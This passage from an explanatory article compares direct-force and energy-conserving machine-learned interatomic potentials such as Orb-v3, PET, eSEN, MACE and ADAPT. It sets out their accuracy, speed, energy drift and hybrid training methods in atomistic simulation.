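The true forces are conservative, so a direct-force model that fits them perfectly would be conservative too. Larger models and datasets should therefore reduce the problem. *Orb-v3* (Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that they do. The team released conservative and direct versions of the same design, with and without a limit of 20 neighbours. The table covers the versions trained on tens of millions of structures from OMat24, a DFT dataset. The conservation test used one material and the Orb-v3 family as a whole.

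| Orb-v3 version | Conserves energy | Thermal conductivity error | Steps per second, 1,000 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, no neighbour limit | Yes | 0.216 | 28 |
| Conservative, 20 neighbours | No | 0.413 | 41 |
| Direct, no neighbour limit | No | 0.575 | 125 |
| Direct, 20 neighbours | No (largest drift) | 0.472 | 217 |

The earlier direct-force model, Orb-v2, had a thermal conductivity error of 1.73, so direct-force models improved a great deal in one generation. Rhodes and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions of such properties don't require conservative forces. But the new models also used smoother descriptions of the atoms' surroundings, so the larger dataset may not explain all of the improvement.

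They had less success with a smaller dataset, which the direct-force models overfitted. They solved this by training those models on a conservative model's predictions instead of the original DFT results. This produced their most accurate direct-force model for thermal conductivity, with an error of 0.348, but part of that accuracy comes from the conservative model.

Direct forces also make larger simulations possible. With 100,000 atoms, the conservative versions of Orb-v3 ran out of memory on a single high-end processor, while the direct version with 20 neighbours completed a step in under half a second. A direct version also simulated an enzyme in water, with more than 20,000 atoms, for over 700 picoseconds. The enzyme kept its shape, although it was very different from anything in the training data. But a thermostat held the temperature at 300 K, so the run doesn't show that the forces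 conserved energy. Rhodes and colleagues recommend the conservative version without a neighbour limit for constant-energy simulations.

A year later, *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) scaled PET up to 730 million parameters. The team used both the conservative and direct versions to find stable structures for 256,963 crystals and checked whether each crystal kept its original symmetry. With a tolerance of 0.01 Å, 70 per cent did so with conservative forces and 16 per cent with direct ones. With a tolerance of 0.1 Å, the figures were 88 and 81 per cent, so the direct forces usually distorted the structure only slightly. However, the vibration patterns they produced often differed significantly from those of the conservative version, and the team considers conservative forces the safer choice for that calculation.

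Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues also found that direct-force models often did worse than conservative models in practical calculations, even when their test errors were equal or lower. They recommend using direct forces to prepare or speed up a conservative model, not to replace it.

They argue that scale may help less with conservation than with other physical rules. A network can learn that rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy if the training data include rotated copies, but there is no comparable way to make copies that teach conservation. For a structure of 30 atoms, the Jacobian of the forces has 90 rows and columns. Conservation requires 4,005 pairs of its entries to match, and ordinary training data contain no direct information about them.

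Errors must also be very small in long simulations. At the direct PET's heating rate of 7 degrees per picosecond, the temperature would rise by 7,000 degrees in a nanosecond. Keeping the rise below 1 degree would require a heating rate more than 7,000 times lower.

By November 2026, the choice between direct and energy-conserving forces still depended on the task, according to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, a review by Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026). They consider direct forces sufficient for some searches for stable structures but warn that these searches may not converge. Matbench Discovery, the field's best-known leaderboard, can't settle the question because its combined score covers crystal stability, relaxed structures and thermal conductivity, but includes no simulation of atoms in motion.

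### Using both kinds of force

Training with direct forces first can keep most of the speed. Fu and colleagues trained eSEN for 60 passes through the data with direct forces, removed the part of the network that output them, and trained for 40 more passes with forces derived from the energy. The result was more accurate than a model trained with energy-derived forces for all 100 passes, and training took 40 per cent less time. The 730-million-parameter PET used the same two stages. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) also uses direct forces to reduce the compute needed for pre-training, but notes that the gains don't always carry over to physical calculations.

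Another option is to use both kinds of force in one simulation. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti trained one network to output direct forces as well as an energy. Their simulation used the direct forces for most steps and corrected the motion with conservative forces every eighth step. If a conservative evaluation takes twice as much computation as a direct one, this should add about an eighth to the computation needed for a purely direct simulation. In practice it added about 20 per cent. The results for water were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and hydrogen and oxygen had the same temperature within statistical error.

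Conservative models are also becoming faster. Lysogorskiy and colleagues report that code written for specific processors made their conservative models about five times faster without changing the predictions. This speedup is larger than the usual gain from predicting forces directly, although similar engineering might speed up direct-force models too. *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) reports faster simulations that still conserve energy.

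### A stable simulation can still be wrong

Conservative forces keep the learned energy constant, but that energy may be inaccurate for a new material. The DFT energy can then rise and fall during the motion while the learned energy stays constant, as with the learned spring that was slightly too stiff. *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics* (2026) analyses this effect for many atoms and finds that its size depends on the atoms' direction of motion.

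Passing a conservation test like the one Fu and colleagues used is therefore only a first requirement. They found that among models that passed, those with lower test errors also predicted vibrations and thermal conductivity better, but test error was a much poorer guide for models that failed.

Even the force error can hide important mistakes. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti point out that fast vibrations within molecules produce the largest forces, and these forces dominate the average error. In their water data, the forces within molecules were about four times as large as the net forces on whole molecules. A model could predict the fast vibrations well and still be wrong about the slower rearrangements that matter most in many applications.

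The strongest recent example of direct forces doing better is a study of defects in silicon. In *ADAPT*, Dramko, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a direct-force transformer and a conservative MACE model on the same calculations, then tested both on 100 held-out structures.

| Model | Force error (meV/Å) | Error in relaxed structure |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, direct | 12.6 | 6.7 |
| MACE, conservative, trained on silicon defects | 16.1 | 12.6 |
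| MACE, conservative, best of three general versions | 28.3 | – |

Dramko and colleagues argue that a conservative model guarantees only that its predictions agree with its own learned energy, which may be wrong. Their model, ADAPT, gives up that guarantee for more accurate forces. Comparing it with MACE doesn't isolate the effect of conservation, because ADAPT also considers every pair of atoms, while MACE passes information between neighbours. They also didn't design ADAPT for general molecular dynamics, where energy drift would matter more.

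The two MACE results are more informative about new chemistry. Both models derive their forces from an energy, but the one trained on silicon defects had a little over half the force error of the best general version. Energy conservation could not make up for a lack of relevant training data when predicting forces in an unfamiliar material.
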